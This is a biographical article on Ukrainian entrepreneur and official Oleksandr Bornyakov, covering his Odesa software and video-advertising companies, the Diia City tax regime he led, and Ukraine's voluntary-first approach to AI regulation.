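# Oleksandr Bornyakov: career in technology business, Ukrainian government and AI policy

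## Software companies and Odesa politics, 2007–2019

Oleksandr Bornyakov (Олександр Борняков, also spelled Borniakov, and often Alex Bornyakov in English) is a Ukrainian technology entrepreneur and former government official who chairs the supervisory board of Brave1, the state cluster that funds, tests and promotes defence technology. He worked at Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation from October 2019 to July 2026, first as a deputy minister and for the last six months as acting minister. Before that, he built software and advertising companies in the Black Sea port of Odesa for about twelve years. For part of that time he was also an elected member of the regional council and then the city council.

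Most accounts of Bornyakov's business years come from him, his companies or conference programmes, and they sometimes differ on what he founded. He has a marketing degree from the National Aviation University in Kyiv, an MBA from the University of New Brunswick in Canada and a master's in public administration from Columbia University in New York. Two speaker biographies, the Blockchain Association's *Oleksandr Bornyakov Bio* (2023) and UTomorrow's *Alex Bornyakov*, list the two foreign degrees without years.

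In the mid-2000s Bornyakov was a system administrator at an internet club in Izmail, a Danube town in the south-west of Odesa region, according to a Kyiv Post profile by Denys Krasnikov (2016).

### SoftTechnics and Intersog

Bornyakov founded SoftTechnics in 2007 to develop websites, mobile apps and games, according to iForum's *Alex Bornyakov* (2016), a speaker page for a large internet conference in Kyiv. SoftTechnics was an outsourcing business. Outsourcing firms in Odesa employ programmers who cost less than those in a city like Chicago, and profit by charging clients more than they spend on wages and rent. SoftTechnics mainly sold offshore development centres and "dedicated teams", meaning programmers employed by the supplier who work for a single client for as long as the client wants them.

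A firm of this kind owns little apart from its contracts, so its profit depends heavily on whom it can hire and for how much. Intersog (2014), a Chicago software developer that already ran two centres in Ukraine, announced on 2 June 2014 that it had bought SoftTechnics for $2.5 million in cash and stock. Alexei Lupanov, then chief executive of SoftTechnics, said the deal would end "salary races" and the poaching of staff. The price is Intersog's own figure, and Intersog did not say how much of it was cash, so the value of what the sellers received depends on how one values Intersog's shares.

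Intersog did not mention Bornyakov in the announcement. According to his iForum biography, he became managing partner after the sale, and the Kyiv Post later described him as a former board chairman of Intersog Ukraine, the local arm. These descriptions are broadly consistent, but the biography that the ministry's press office supplied for Irish Tech News' *Alex Bornyakov, A State in a Smartphone, Ukraine* credits him with having "founded and managed" Intersog itself. He founded SoftTechnics, the Odesa company that Intersog bought. Intersog dates its own founding to 2005, two years before SoftTechnics existed, and its chief executive at the time of the purchase was Igor Fedulov.

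### VertaMedia and how video advertising pays

His better-known company was VertaMedia, founded in 2008 with headquarters in New York and an office in Odesa. He became its chief executive in 2012. Newspapers tend to call him the founder, but his own conference biography uses "co-founded", and the company also calls Yuriy Gorokhov a co-founder.

VertaMedia's business was video monetisation, in this case earning money by showing advertisements to people who watch video. Each time a visitor to a news site presses play, the site (the "publisher") has a few seconds of advertising time to sell. Advertisers' buying systems differ in the price they pay per thousand ads shown, the share of offers they accept (the fill rate), and how long they take to respond. The usual method in those years was a "waterfall", in which the video player offered the slot to one buyer at a time, moving down a list until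 one accepted.

The order of the list matters. In an invented example, a site has 1,000 views to sell. Buyer A pays $10 per thousand ads but accepts only 30% of offers, while Buyer B pays $6 and accepts 90%.

- With A first, A takes 300 views for $3.00, and B takes 630 of the remaining 700 for $3.78. The total is $6.78.
- With B first, B takes 900 views for $5.40, and A takes 30 of the remaining 100 for $0.30. The total is $5.70.

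So A should go first, unless A is slow. If a third of the 700 viewers whom A turned down close the page while they wait, B is offered only about 467 of them, takes 420 and pays $2.52. The total drops to $5.52, so B should go first in that case. With the better order and no delay, a platform that keeps a fifth of the revenue would earn about $1.36 on these 1,000 views, so it needs millions of views.

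VertaMedia sold software to do this sorting. In a press release for its Intelli product, the company described an algorithm that combined live data with past results and built the waterfall automatically from price, fill rate and average response time. Bornyakov, quoted there as chief executive and co-founder, said publishers were reporting more efficient ad responses. This is the company's own account of its product, though the mechanism is common in the industry.

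The published figures for VertaMedia, now Adtelligent, mostly measure its growth. *Inc.* magazine's list of the 5,000 fastest-growing private companies in the United States ranked it No. 848 in 2016 and No. 552 in 2017. Deloitte's Technology Fast 500, a similar list for North American technology firms, ranked it No. 180 and then No. 137. The company itself publicised the 2017 results. Both lists rank firms by percentage growth in revenue, which favours those that started small, so a high rank is little indication of a company's absolute size.

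The only valuation of VertaMedia in circulation is $50 million. The Ukrainian technology site AIN.UA put it in the headline of a profile in December 2015, and in August 2016 the Kyiv Post's *25 trailblazing business leaders in Ukraine* described the company as "now valued at up to $50 million", which makes the figure a maximum. The newspaper gave no source for it and mentioned no investment or sale that might have set it. It is probably a founder's or journalist's estimate.

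Bornyakov's official biographies regularly cite that list and call it a ranking, though it was only partly one. The editors picked a top five and then twenty further "outstanding persons", including Bornyakov. They left out the country's richest people to favour those who had created new wealth, and conceded that such lists are subjective. His biographies also mention a prize for best chief executive or chief operating officer at the IT BIZ Awards in 2015.

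Bornyakov was no longer running VertaMedia when it changed its name to Adtelligent. On 30 January 2018 Adtelligent (2018) announced the new name together with a product for header bidding, a technique in which a web page invites bids from many buyers at once before it picks an ad, instead of offering the space to one buyer at a time. The chief executive, Diego Sanchez, presented it. He complained that the advertising industry had come between publishers and their buyers, "reaching into their pockets at every step", and said that Adtelligent would sell publishers tools to run their own auctions. The company has continued to appear in growth rankings since, but those later results date from Bornyakov's years in government.

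### Clickky, WannaBiz and the American route

Two smaller ventures overlapped with these. One was Clickky, which began in 2010. It found new users for mobile apps and helped app makers earn money from advertising. According to Bornyakov's iForum biography, where he is listed as co-founder and partner, the company had more than 60 employees in four offices in Europe and the United States in 2016. According to the Kyiv Post's 2016 list, Vadim Rogovskiy founded an advertising network called Clickburner in 2010 and turned it into Clickky in 2013. Bornyakov is not mentioned in that account. Perhaps he joined as an early partner; the Kyiv Post later described him only as a former board member.

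Rogovskiy and Bornyakov were also co-founders of WannaBiz, one of the first start-up incubators in Ukraine, and Bornyakov was its managing partner from June 2012. An incubator gives very young companies advice, contacts and often a little money, usually for a share of the business.

In April 2016 Bornyakov was scheduled to give a twenty-minute talk at iForum on how to start an IT or digital business in the USA. He suited the topic because VertaMedia was a New York company with staff in Odesa. Ukrainian founders who wanted foreign customers and investors often set up their companies this way. Three years later, as a deputy minister, he told a reporter that the state should make this arrangement unnecessary.

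### Seats on two councils

Bornyakov entered politics in 2010, early in his business career, when he won a seat from a party list on the Odesa Regional Council, the province's elected assembly. He chaired the council's commission on informatisation and communications. Such commissions examine draft decisions before the full council votes on them. Local deputies in Ukraine normally keep their jobs, so the post was compatible with running companies.

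He may also have run for parliament in 2012, when a candidate named Oleksandr Serhiyovych Bornyakov stood in constituency 142 for Batkivshchyna, the party of the then imprisoned former prime minister Yulia Tymoshenko. The candidate's programme is on the election commission's site as *Програма кандидата у народні депутати від ВО «Батьківщина»* ("Programme of a candidate for people's deputy from Batkivshchyna"). The full name, including the patronymic, matches the one in the January 2026 cabinet order quoted in UNN's *The government appointed an interim head of the Ministry of Digital Transformation* (2026), and the programme's local promises concern Bessarabia, the part of Odesa region where Izmail lies. But the candidate gave no birth date or occupation, so the match is likely but not certain.

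Most of the programme follows the opposition's national platform. Bornyakov swore to resign if he broke his pledges, which included publishing his income and spending regularly and voting only in person. Deputies in Kyiv were notorious for voting with absent colleagues' cards. For the constituency, he promised better drinking water, electric heating for apartment blocks in the town of Artsyz, and deregulation to help small business. The programme does not mention technology. His biographies do not mention a seat in parliament.

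In 2015 he moved to the Odesa City Council, where he represented Samopomich ("Self-Reliance"), the party of Lviv mayor Andriy Sadovyi. He chaired the council's commission on economic and investment policy, trade, international relations and IT while he was also a managing partner of technology firms. The same year he joined the Odessa IT-Cluster, an association meant to bring local government, business and education together to develop the region's IT industry. He also joined My City, a project to raise money from residents for improvements to Odesa.

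Krasnikov's August 2016 profile in the Kyiv Post was headlined "IT man, Odesa deputy Bornyakov wants to see more professionals in politics". This wish was common in Ukraine after the 2014 revolution, when several people from business and finance took government posts. Among them were the investment banker Natalie Jaresko, who became finance minister, and the fund manager Aivaras Abromavicius, who became economy minister. Both are on the Kyiv Post's list of 25 business leaders.

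### A new ministry in Kyiv

Bornyakov's opening came with a change of government. Volodymyr Zelensky won the presidency in spring 2019, and on 29 August parliament approved a cabinet under Oleksiy Honcharuk. It included a new Ministry of Digital Transformation, which replaced a state agency for electronic governance. The first minister was Mykhailo Fedorov, who had run the digital side of Zelensky's election campaign and held the post until January 2026.

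Fedorov's main project had the name "state in a smartphone". By 2024 all public services were to be available online, a fifth of them with no official involved at all, and a citizen would fill in one form for everything a given event in life required. A couple registering a birth, for instance, would not have to take the same papers to several offices. The ministry also set itself targets for the same year in three other areas:

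- high-speed internet for 95% of settlements, their public facilities and transport infrastructure
- digital skills training for six million people
- a 10% share of GDP for the IT industry

In November 2019, after reports that the draft budget included no money for the "state in a smartphone", Honcharuk said that the digitisation spending planned by each ministry and the separate budget for Fedorov's ministry would together be enough.

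The main product, a phone app and web portal called Diia ("action" in Ukrainian), launched on 6 February 2020. The app holds digital versions of official documents, beginning with driving licences and vehicle registrations. People and businesses can use the app or the portal to apply for public services without visiting an office. The government has also polled users through Diia. In a May 2022 poll, almost 59% of those who voted favoured letting citizens own weapons for personal protection. Diia City, a later legal and tax regime for technology companies, shares the name but has no part in the app's daily use.

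A Ukrainian minister has a first deputy and several other deputies, each responsible for a policy area that the minister assigns. The cabinet appoints and dismisses these deputies, who are political appointees outside the career civil service. The state secretary manages the ministry's staff. An undated leadership list from the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine has Fedorov first, followed by Oleksiy Vyskub as first deputy, Bornyakov and Valeriya Ionan as deputies, and Ivan Turchak as state secretary. A deputy minister can draft a bill and argue for it in public, but needs the minister and the cabinet to put it before parliament, and parliament to pass it.

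In October 2019 the cabinet appointed Bornyakov as one of eight new deputy ministers and made him responsible for the IT industry. In December he discussed problems familiar to owners of outsourcing firms and start-up funds with the Kyiv Post. The ministry estimated that up to 40,000 IT jobs were vacant for lack of qualified people. Bornyakov said he had found no suitable Ukrainian law under which to set up a venture capital fund: "Even if you want to find funding, you have to go abroad." He wanted legal protections so that companies would not have to register in Cyprus or the United States.

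The same article is the best evidence of his business ties then. It described him as a former board member of Clickky, former managing partner of WannaBiz, former board chairman of Intersog Ukraine and the founder of Adtelligent. He had stopped being Adtelligent's chief executive by January 2018 at the latest. The Kyiv Post did not report whether Bornyakov had kept a stake in any of the four companies. A deputy minister can leave every board and still own shares, because Ukrainian anti-corruption law requires incoming officials to hand the management of their shares to someone else and declare them every year, but not to sell them.

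## Deputy minister for the IT industry and Diia City, 2019–2025

Bornyakov said he got the job because Fedorov wanted someone to deal with business on the ministry's behalf. In an early ForkLog interview, *Ukraine's Deputy Minister of Digital Transformation*, he said he had spent the previous two years living and studying in the United States.

His brief was to expand the IT sector, raise its share of the economy and increase high-tech exports. In December 2019 the Kyiv Post reported that the $5.4 billion sector was growing by up to 30% a year and was the country's second-largest export industry, after agriculture. Bornyakov said state institutions trained roughly 70,000 IT specialists a year and private ones about 15,000. With that many graduates, the industry's unfilled jobs were at least partly due to a lack of skills, and he blamed public universities for adapting too slowly.

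The harder problem was tax. About nine in ten IT specialists worked as individual entrepreneurs, registering as one-person businesses and selling services to companies, which meant both sides paid much less tax than they would on a salary. Many of these specialists in practice had one full-time job, and the law was unclear on whether they were really employees. Large foreign companies with strict compliance rules therefore stayed away from Ukraine, and the state collected little tax from a booming industry. Bornyakov wanted companies to hire more regular staff without driving them and their programmers to neighbouring countries.

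The ministry responded with Diia City, a special legal regime for IT companies. Parliament passed the law on 15 July 2021, and most of it took effect on 14 August, according to Avellum's *Ukraine Introduces Special Legal Regime for IT Companies*. The law sets a minimum term of 25 years for the regime. Diia City opened to companies on 8 February 2022, sixteen days before Russia's full-scale invasion.

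### Who may join

Bornyakov wrote the foreword to the official guide, Diia.City's *Дія.City — це просто* ("Diia City is simple"), which sets out the conditions. An established company must:

- be registered in Ukraine and earn at least 90% of its income from listed activities, such as programming, computer games, cybersecurity, and the design and production of drones
- have at least nine employees or specialists on gig contracts (individual entrepreneurs do not count)
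- pay these people at least €1,200 a month on average, before tax

A start-up can join with fewer people if it is no more than 24 months old and its income in the previous year was below a ceiling (about UAH 9.3 million in the guide). Companies cannot join if they have Russian owners or if the Ukrainian state holds a share in them.

To join Diia City, a company declares that it meets the conditions, and it becomes a resident if the ministry does not reply within ten working days. Most of the checking happens after admission. Residents report on their first three full months and then once a year, normally with an independent auditor's opinion.

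### The choice of company tax

A Diia City company can pay either the ordinary 18% tax on profit or a 9% tax on "withdrawn capital", which is due only when money leaves the business. If a company makes a profit of UAH 10 million and spends it all on developing a new product in Ukraine, it owes UAH 1.8 million under the profit tax but may owe nothing under the withdrawn capital tax. If a company on the withdrawn capital tax later pays its owners a dividend of UAH 5 million, it owes UAH 450,000. The owners pay no personal income tax on the dividend, provided the company pays dividends no more than once every two years.

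About 39% of active residents used the 9% rate on 1 January 2026, down 8.3 percentage points from a year earlier, according to dev.ua's *In 2025, residents of "Diya.City" paid UAH 13.7 billion more* (2026). Danylo Hetmantsev, who chairs parliament's finance committee and supplied the figures, concluded that businesses found the ordinary profit tax more rational. The details in the guide suggest two reasons. Many payments besides dividends count as withdrawals, including investments abroad and some financial aid. Also, a small resident on the profit tax, with income of up to UAH 40 million a year, can use any number of individual entrepreneurs.

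For everyone else, payments to entrepreneurs and other businesses on simplified taxation have been limited since 2025 to 20% of a resident company's total costs, down from 50% in 2024. The company pays tax on anything above that, at 9% or 18% depending on the tax system it has chosen.

### Gig contracts and ownership of code

A gig contract is a civil-law contract that only Diia City residents can offer. The labour code does not apply to it, but the specialist gets some of the protection of a job:

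- at least 17 working days of paid leave a year
- sick pay and a maternity break of at least 70 days, during which the company cannot end the contract
- a working week of no more than 40 hours, unless the two sides agree on irregular hours
- no fines, though the company can recover damage to its property from up to 20% of monthly pay

The State Tax Service of Ukraine treats pay for annual leave under a gig contract as ordinary income and taxes it at 18%, although pay for work under the same contract is taxed at 5%.

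Residents can also sign non-compete agreements, in which a specialist promises not to work for rivals. According to the guide, these are optional, separate from the gig contract and limited to people with access to confidential information, and the company has to pay for them. It was unclear at first how enforceable they would be. Lawyers on a panel covered by IT Ukraine, an industry association, expected court cases to reveal the new law's risks.

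Rights to programs and databases written for a Diia City resident company belong to the company unless the contract says otherwise. This matters most when someone wants to buy or invest in the company, because an early programmer who never signed over the rights could otherwise own part of the product. The law also gave residents several legal tools from English law for dealing with investors, including the convertible loan, which the company either repays or turns into a share of the business. Bornyakov had complained in 2019 that founders had to go abroad for such arrangements.

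### The same pay under three systems

This example uses 2026 tax rates and a programmer paid UAH 100,000 (about €2,000) a month. SUD.UA's *Diia City Benefits for Startups* (2026), which explains a tax ruling of June 2026, gives the rates for Diia City and ordinary employment. UNN's *Taxes for individual entrepreneurs in 2026* gives the rates for entrepreneurs in the third tax group, the one programmers normally use. The military levy is a wartime tax on income.

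| UAH a month | Ordinary employment | Individual entrepreneur | Diia City (employee or gig contract) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax or single tax | 18,000 (18%) | 5,000 (5%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Military levy | 5,000 (5%) | 1,000 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Social contribution | 22,000, paid by the company | 1,902, paid by the entrepreneur | 1,902, paid by the company |
| Programmer keeps | 77,000 | 92,098 | 90,000 |
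| Company spends | 122,000 | 100,000 | 101,902 |
| State receives | 45,000 | 7,902 | 11,902 |

Diia City therefore offers a large saving only over ordinary employment. A programmer there keeps about UAH 2,100 less than one working as an entrepreneur and costs the company UAH 1,900 more, in return for paid leave and a clearer legal position.

The gap was smaller when Diia City opened. The levy on pay there was 1.5%, according to the State Tax Service of Ukraine (2022), and entrepreneurs in the third group paid none. The state would have received UAH 1,500 more from the Diia City programmer than from the entrepreneur, compared with UAH 4,000 more now.

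### The industry's objections

Many programmers and their employers opposed the plan. On 11 February 2021 owners and directors of more than 100 companies met in Kharkiv, then one of the country's main IT centres, and answered a poll that the Kharkiv IT Cluster (2021) published. Nine in ten considered it crucial to keep the entrepreneur model, and 80% were not ready to join Diia City as then proposed. Half said they would move their business abroad if parliament passed the accompanying tax bill, and a quarter were ready to go into the shadow economy.

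They mainly feared that a voluntary regime would become compulsory in practice. The government was considering separate proposals to reclassify entrepreneurs as employees, which, if passed, would have made companies choose between Diia City and full employment taxes. The companies also objected to compulsory membership of a self-regulatory body. Oleksandr Medovoi, who headed the Cluster's supervisory board, called the gig contract an experimental model that nobody had tried. Programmers worried about non-compete clauses.

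Bornyakov treated some of the criticism as misinformation, and publicly advised people who spread "fakes" about Diia City to engage in constructive dialogue instead. The law that parliament passed did more to address the critics' concerns. Deloitte noted at the time that it did not prohibit the entrepreneur model, and the published entry conditions do not include membership of a self-regulatory body.

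This did not win over the workers. In a December 2021 survey by DOU, a website for Ukrainian developers, 80% of respondents opposed Diia City. When DOU asked again in November 2024, 58% of about 2,000 respondents opposed it and 27% supported it, according to dev.ua's *Only 27% of IT specialists support "Diia.City"*. Readers chose whether to answer, so the figures may overstate the opposition.

In 2024, 81% of those who explained their doubts said a new tax law proved that the 25-year guarantee was worthless. Their objection was reasonable, because parliament had kept the 5% income tax but was raising the military levy from 1.5% to 5%. The total deduction, which is what matters to a programmer, went from 6.5% of pay to 10%. More than half also feared that the state would use Diia City to abolish the entrepreneur model.

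The state has not abolished entrepreneur contracts, and the threatened exodus over the tax law did not happen, though the war soon gave companies other reasons to move staff abroad. But pressure on entrepreneurs grew. The 20% limit gives resident companies a reason to move people to other contracts, and dev.ua reported that EPAM, one of the largest employers in the industry, would cut benefits for its entrepreneurs from 2026 because of Diia City. The 2021 critics were wrong about a legal obligation to switch but partly right about the pressure, since a programmer may have little choice once the employer has joined.

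In October 2025 Hetmantsev still called Diia City an effective tool for developing the sector, according to dev.ua's *Hetmantsev told how much taxes residents of "Diia.City" paid* (2025). By June 2026 he was complaining that it had not changed the industry's reliance on entrepreneurs in four and a half years. The ministry, by then under Bornyakov, replied that Diia City was never meant to destroy that model, and that at most 5% of the 175,000 or more specialists in resident companies worked that way, according to dev.ua's *Of the 175,000 IT professionals from resident companies of "Diya.City", only 5%*. Both claims can be true, since the ministry counted only resident companies and Hetmantsev was talking about the whole industry.

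The same month, Bornyakov sued Hetmantsev for defamation. According to dev.ua's *Protection of honor, dignity and business reputation*, the case concerns posts in which Hetmantsev accused him of corruption, not the rules of Diia City. Bornyakov's lawyer said the MP would have to prove his statements in court.

### Growth and its causes

Diia City had more than 300 residents in August 2022 and over 760 at the end of 2023. The number grew from about 1,500 to 3,400 in the year to December 2025, according to dev.ua's *The number of residents of "Diia.City" doubled last year* (2026). When Bornyakov left the ministry in July 2026, he said Diia City had over 4,500 residents and 187,000 specialists, and that it had brought in more than UAH 93 billion in taxes since its launch. Residents paid about two-thirds of that after the start of 2025. They paid UAH 27.9 billion in the first half of 2026, 75%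 more than a year earlier, according to dev.ua's *Residents of "Diia.City" replenished the budget by almost ₴28 billion* (2026).

These totals show that companies wanted to join, but not how much new business or tax revenue Diia City created, because they include all the taxes a company pays after joining, even if it had already been paying taxes for ten years. In a survey of residents by Diia City United (2024), the residents' association, 76% of respondents were established businesses and 24% were start-ups. Asked what attracted them, 94% picked the low tax rates and only 12% picked the legal tools from English law.

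Most of the recent growth in tax revenue came from new members. In the first eight months of 2025, 2,318 active residents paid UAH 19.5 billion, compared with UAH 10.8 billion from 1,339 residents in the same months of 2024, according to the State Tax Service of Ukraine's *Diia City* (2025). The average payment per company rose from UAH 8.1 million to about 8.4 million, even though the military levy on pay more than tripled between the two periods, so the new members were probably smaller than the existing ones.

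The effect on the budget depends on how these people would otherwise have worked. At the rates in the table, the state gains UAH 4,000 a month when a programmer on UAH 100,000 moves from an entrepreneur's contract to Diia City, and loses about UAH 33,000 when one moves from ordinary employment. In 2019 the industry had roughly nine entrepreneurs for every employee. If nine entrepreneurs and one employee joined, each on UAH 100,000, the state would gain UAH 36,000 a month and lose about UAH 33,000, roughly breaking even. Any larger benefit has to come from companies that grew faster, or stayed in Ukraine, because of Diia City. Estimating that would require comparing them with similar companies that did not join.

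The war gave companies another reason to join. Companies that the state recognises as critical to the economy can exempt some staff from the draft, and resident status is one of the criteria for recognition. According to the guide, the exemption is available to staff on employment contracts but not to gig specialists. Intellias, a large outsourcing company, became a resident in February 2024, and its representative told dev.ua that the exemption was a key factor in its use of employment contracts. The government has since tightened the requirements for IT companies. By the start of 2026 about one resident in seven was a defence-technology company, so some of the growth reflects demand for weapons.

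The government expressed doubts in its revenue strategy to 2030 about whether the Diia City regime is appropriate, razomua.media reported, but it had no plans to cancel the regime in the near term.

### Virtual assets and wartime fundraising

Bornyakov had mined and sold cryptocurrency and invested in token sales before he joined the government, and legalising virtual assets was one of his first projects. The ministry signed a memorandum with Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Binance was to register a company in Ukraine and advise on the legislation. He told ForkLog that the most important thing about Binance was its name, since other exchanges got in touch after the signing. The draft legislation he described would have exempted cryptocurrency income from value added tax for five years and taxed investment income at 5%.

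Six years after the Binance memorandum, the virtual-asset market still had no working legal framework. Parliament passed a law on virtual assets in February 2022 and Zelensky signed it in March, but it takes effect only once parliament has amended the tax code. A bill to do this passed its first reading in September 2025. The Diia.City guide includes virtual-asset services among the activities open to residents, with a note that companies cannot yet provide them because the legislation is incomplete.

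Two days after the invasion, the government published wallet addresses for cryptocurrency donations. In March 2022 the ministry and several cryptocurrency companies launched a fund called Aid for Ukraine. FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, converted donations into ordinary money. When FTX collapsed that November, a rumour spread online that Ukraine had invested foreign aid in it. Bornyakov denied this and said that the fund had only used FTX to convert donations.

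In August 2022, Bornyakov also published a promotional article, *Why Ukraine is going all in on tech to rebuild its economy*, inviting the global technology industry to invest in Ukraine and lead its "digital revolution" (Bornyakov, 2022). He cited Ukraine's IT service exports, which rose 23% from a year earlier to $3.74 billion in the first half of 2022, while exports of energy and farm products fell.

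### uResidency and the Ukrainian Startup Fund

The same article announced an electronic residency programme, later named uResidency. It lets foreigners register a business in Ukraine and pay tax there without coming to the country, much as Estonia has done since 2014. Testing began in December 2023. The State Tax Service of Ukraine puts e-residents in the third group of entrepreneurs, much the same arrangement that the ministry hoped local programmers would leave.

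In 2019 Bornyakov became secretary of the supervisory board of the Ukrainian Startup Fund, a state fund that gives young companies grants, training and vouchers for travel to international events. In the summer of 2022 the fund and the ministry added grants of up to $35,000 for military technology, a field that Brave1 took up on a larger scale the following year. According to figures Bornyakov gave when he left office, the fund had given more than $25 million to over 760 teams, or about $33,000 each, enough for a prototype or a few months' work. The number of those companies that survived would be a better measure of the fund's success than the number of grants.

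### The move to European integration

In August 2023 the Blockchain Association still listed Bornyakov as deputy minister for IT industry development. By autumn 2025 he was deputy minister for European integration, a post he held until he became acting minister, according to glavnoe.in.ua's *Oleksandr Borniakov appointed acting head of the Ministry of Digital Transformation*. It is unclear exactly when he changed posts. He may have continued to head Diia City for some time afterwards, since the guide with the 2025 tax rates calls him its head.

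Ukraine has been a candidate for EU membership since June 2022, and deputies with this title coordinate their ministries' work to bring national law into line with EU law. For the Ministry of Digital Transformation, the relevant EU law covers telecommunications, electronic signatures and, since 2024, artificial intelligence.

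## Work on AI policy, 2020–2026

In December 2020, before the EU had an AI law, Ukraine's cabinet approved a concept for developing artificial intelligence up to 2030, with priorities in education, science, the economy, defence and public administration. The concept was a plan for government bodies and created no new duties for companies or rights for citizens. *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, by the law firm CMS, lists no dedicated AI law in force. Bornyakov was a deputy minister working on Diia City when the cabinet approved the concept, and it is unclear what part, if any, he had in it.

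The ministry also had an expert committee on AI, with members from companies, research and teaching. The committee called a strategy session with Ukrainian AI companies and drafted a roadmap for regulation, which the ministry presented on 6 October 2023. The roadmap centred on a "bottom-up approach", in which the ministry would first give companies voluntary tools for responsible AI and parliament would adopt a binding law afterwards.

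In the ministry's announcement, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), Bornyakov said that companies would sign voluntary codes of conduct, a White Paper would set out the stages, and the ministry would publish recommendations on how to prepare for the law. Fedorov said in the same announcement that he wanted Ukraine to "lead the AI trend in the world" and talked about AI that spots Russian equipment and guides drones.

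Fedorov wrote in an Atlantic Council article, *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, that companies would at first face "no mandatory requirements or penalties". He expected this period to last two to three years. He named two dangers, identity theft and fake information.

### The case for waiting

In June 2024, the ministry published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* as a consultation document, using American and British aid money. Fedorov wrote the foreword. Bornyakov summarized the argument in the press release, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024), saying that "any drastic moves regarding innovation may slow down the development of the sector," but he did not give an example of a country where this had happened.

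The White Paper gives a fuller case, based mostly on the weakness of the Ukrainian state. The ministry argued that laws on online trade and personal data grew out of decades of offline rules, but AI has no such history, so Ukraine should let others make the first mistakes. It also thought that a ban does little online if people can enforce it only in court. AI law therefore needs a regulator that can quickly order a company to stop, and wartime Ukraine had neither the money nor the specialists for one. The ministry added that if a binding law came too early, the state could not track every company that broke it, and so could not fine them all or ban all their products.

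The shortage of specialists seems a better reason for delay than the cost. For comparison, the ministry cited a British plan to spend £10 million on strengthening existing regulators. Ukraine's economy is about a twentieth the size of Britain's, so a proportionate sum would be around £500,000, though a new authority would cost more than that.

The ministry had little choice about the eventual law. At a meeting in April 2024, EU officials told Ukraine and Moldova that candidate countries must write the EU AI Act into national law and have a working supervisory body before they join. The officials ruled out the Council of Europe's AI convention as a substitute. They set no dates for individual provisions, so Ukraine could decide how fast to adopt them.

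The scheme excludes defence, so it would not cover the military systems that Brave1 promotes. The ministry argued that a Ukrainian law restricting military AI would only help Russia, which would not restrict its own, and that any limits should come from international humanitarian law. The EU AI Act has a similar exemption, as the lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026) point out in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*.

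### What a recruitment company would have to do

Imagine a Kyiv company whose software reads CVs and ranks job applicants for employers. The ministry used automated hiring in the White Paper as an example of a decision where biased AI can do serious harm, so this company should expect attention. During the voluntary stage it can:

1. Answer a set of questions about the product's effects on human rights, which produces a rating of low, medium or high impact. The ministry is adapting a Council of Europe method called HUDERIA for this.
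2. Apply to the "regulatory sandbox", where experts check the product against the requirements of the future law. Places are limited, and the ministry prefers products with a medium or high impact. It also planned a legal advice platform for companies that do not get in.
3. Fill in a web form about its training data, algorithms and measures against bias, and receive a label for its website. The company decides how much to disclose, and the label does not certify anything.
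4. Sign a code of conduct and report on how well it keeps to it.

If the experts find that the software marks down women who have taken career breaks, and the company decides that a fix would cost too much, none of these four tools can force the company to act. A rejected applicant may have a claim under the personal data law, which already protects people from automated decisions with legal consequences, but she would first have to find out that software had rejected her.

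A Ukrainian law that closely followed the EU AI Act would class the company's recruitment software as high-risk, as the Act does. The company would have to test its training data for bias, keep technical records, build in human oversight and assess the product against the rules before selling it. If it didn't fix the career-break problem, a regulator could fine it and order it to correct or withdraw the software. The EU's maximum fine for this kind of breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

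If the company sells to employers in Germany, the EU's rules will apply to it whatever Ukraine does, so the voluntary tools have a commercial use. The ministry cited a survey of 219 AI companies in which 125 had their headquarters outside Ukraine, and took this as a sign that the industry mostly serves foreign markets.

### Critics on both sides

Leading technology companies endorsed a voluntary code in December 2024. In June 2025, 14 companies, including Grammarly, MacPaw and SoftServe, formed a self-regulatory organisation to apply it. They promised to report annually. The Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian NGO, and the IT Ukraine Association were to monitor them.

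Oleksandr Krakovetsky, who runs the software company DevRain, told Mezha for *Ethical implementation of AI* that the companies had only signed a memorandum with no legal force. He said ethics has no clear criteria and asked whether a company would breach the code by using an AI service that copyright holders are suing. He also doubted that Ukrainian firms could afford to follow all the principles, and preferred independent certification for systems that affect people's lives and safety.

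The ministry had already conceded much of this. It wrote in the White Paper that recommendations could not replace a binding law, but that it had no better tool yet. It expected companies to keep their promises to protect their reputations. That is plausible for Grammarly, whose users can leave, but much less so for recruitment software, because employers choose it and applicants may never learn its name.

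Meanwhile, citizens have to wait for enforceable rights. In a poll the ministry cited, 45% of Ukrainians wanted an AI law and 14% opposed one. The researcher Olena Korvat has argued for preventive measures, pointing to the EU's ban on the most dangerous systems and its strict rules for high-risk ones.

As a stopgap, the ministry proposed that Ukrainian NGOs filter complaints about large AI platforms and pass on the valid ones for priority treatment. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google together hold about 84% of the market for generative AI models and platforms, and the ministry claimed that agreements with them could cover about the same share of possible human rights violations. Their actual share of violations is unknown, and a small company's CV-ranking tool could do harm without using their models or platforms.

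Artem Borodatyuk, founder of the Ukrainian technology group FRACTAL, makes the opposite complaint, that the law will come too soon. He wants a "corridor of freedom" of at least ten years, according to dev.ua's *Borodatyuk called on the Ukrainian authorities to postpone strict regulation of AI*. He accepts the European course but thinks early restrictions would hold back the industry. The ministry answered in the White Paper that it had "no moral right" to obstruct EU membership for the benefit of one part of the digital economy. An analyst quoted in European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) warned that strict rules could stifle Ukrainian AI companies if they came too early, but that ignoring European standards would deprive them of market access.

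### The timetable

The ministry's undated web page *Regulation* gives the roadmap's expected dates. Most of the voluntary tools came out roughly on time, but serious work on the law began only in the roadmap's final year.

| Step | Expected | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General and sectoral recommendations | 2023–2026 | 11 published by June |
| White Paper | Draft by 2024, published by 2025 | Consultation version of June 2024 still in use in March |
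| Codes of conduct | 2023–2026 | Code since December 2024, 14 companies in the self-regulatory body |
| Human rights assessment | Pilot by 2024, Ukrainian version by 2026 | Series of workshops held |
| Sandbox | Launch in 2025–2026 | 90 applications and 15 completed audits in a year |
| Ukrainian AI law | Developed by 2026 | Working group first met in June, still at the drafting stage in September |

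The planned date for the law has moved both earlier and later. In *AI regulation* (October 2025), the ministry gave itself until 2027 to build a culture of self-regulation and until 2030 to align national law with EU standards. Bornyakov was deputy minister for European integration by then, but the announcement does not quote him.

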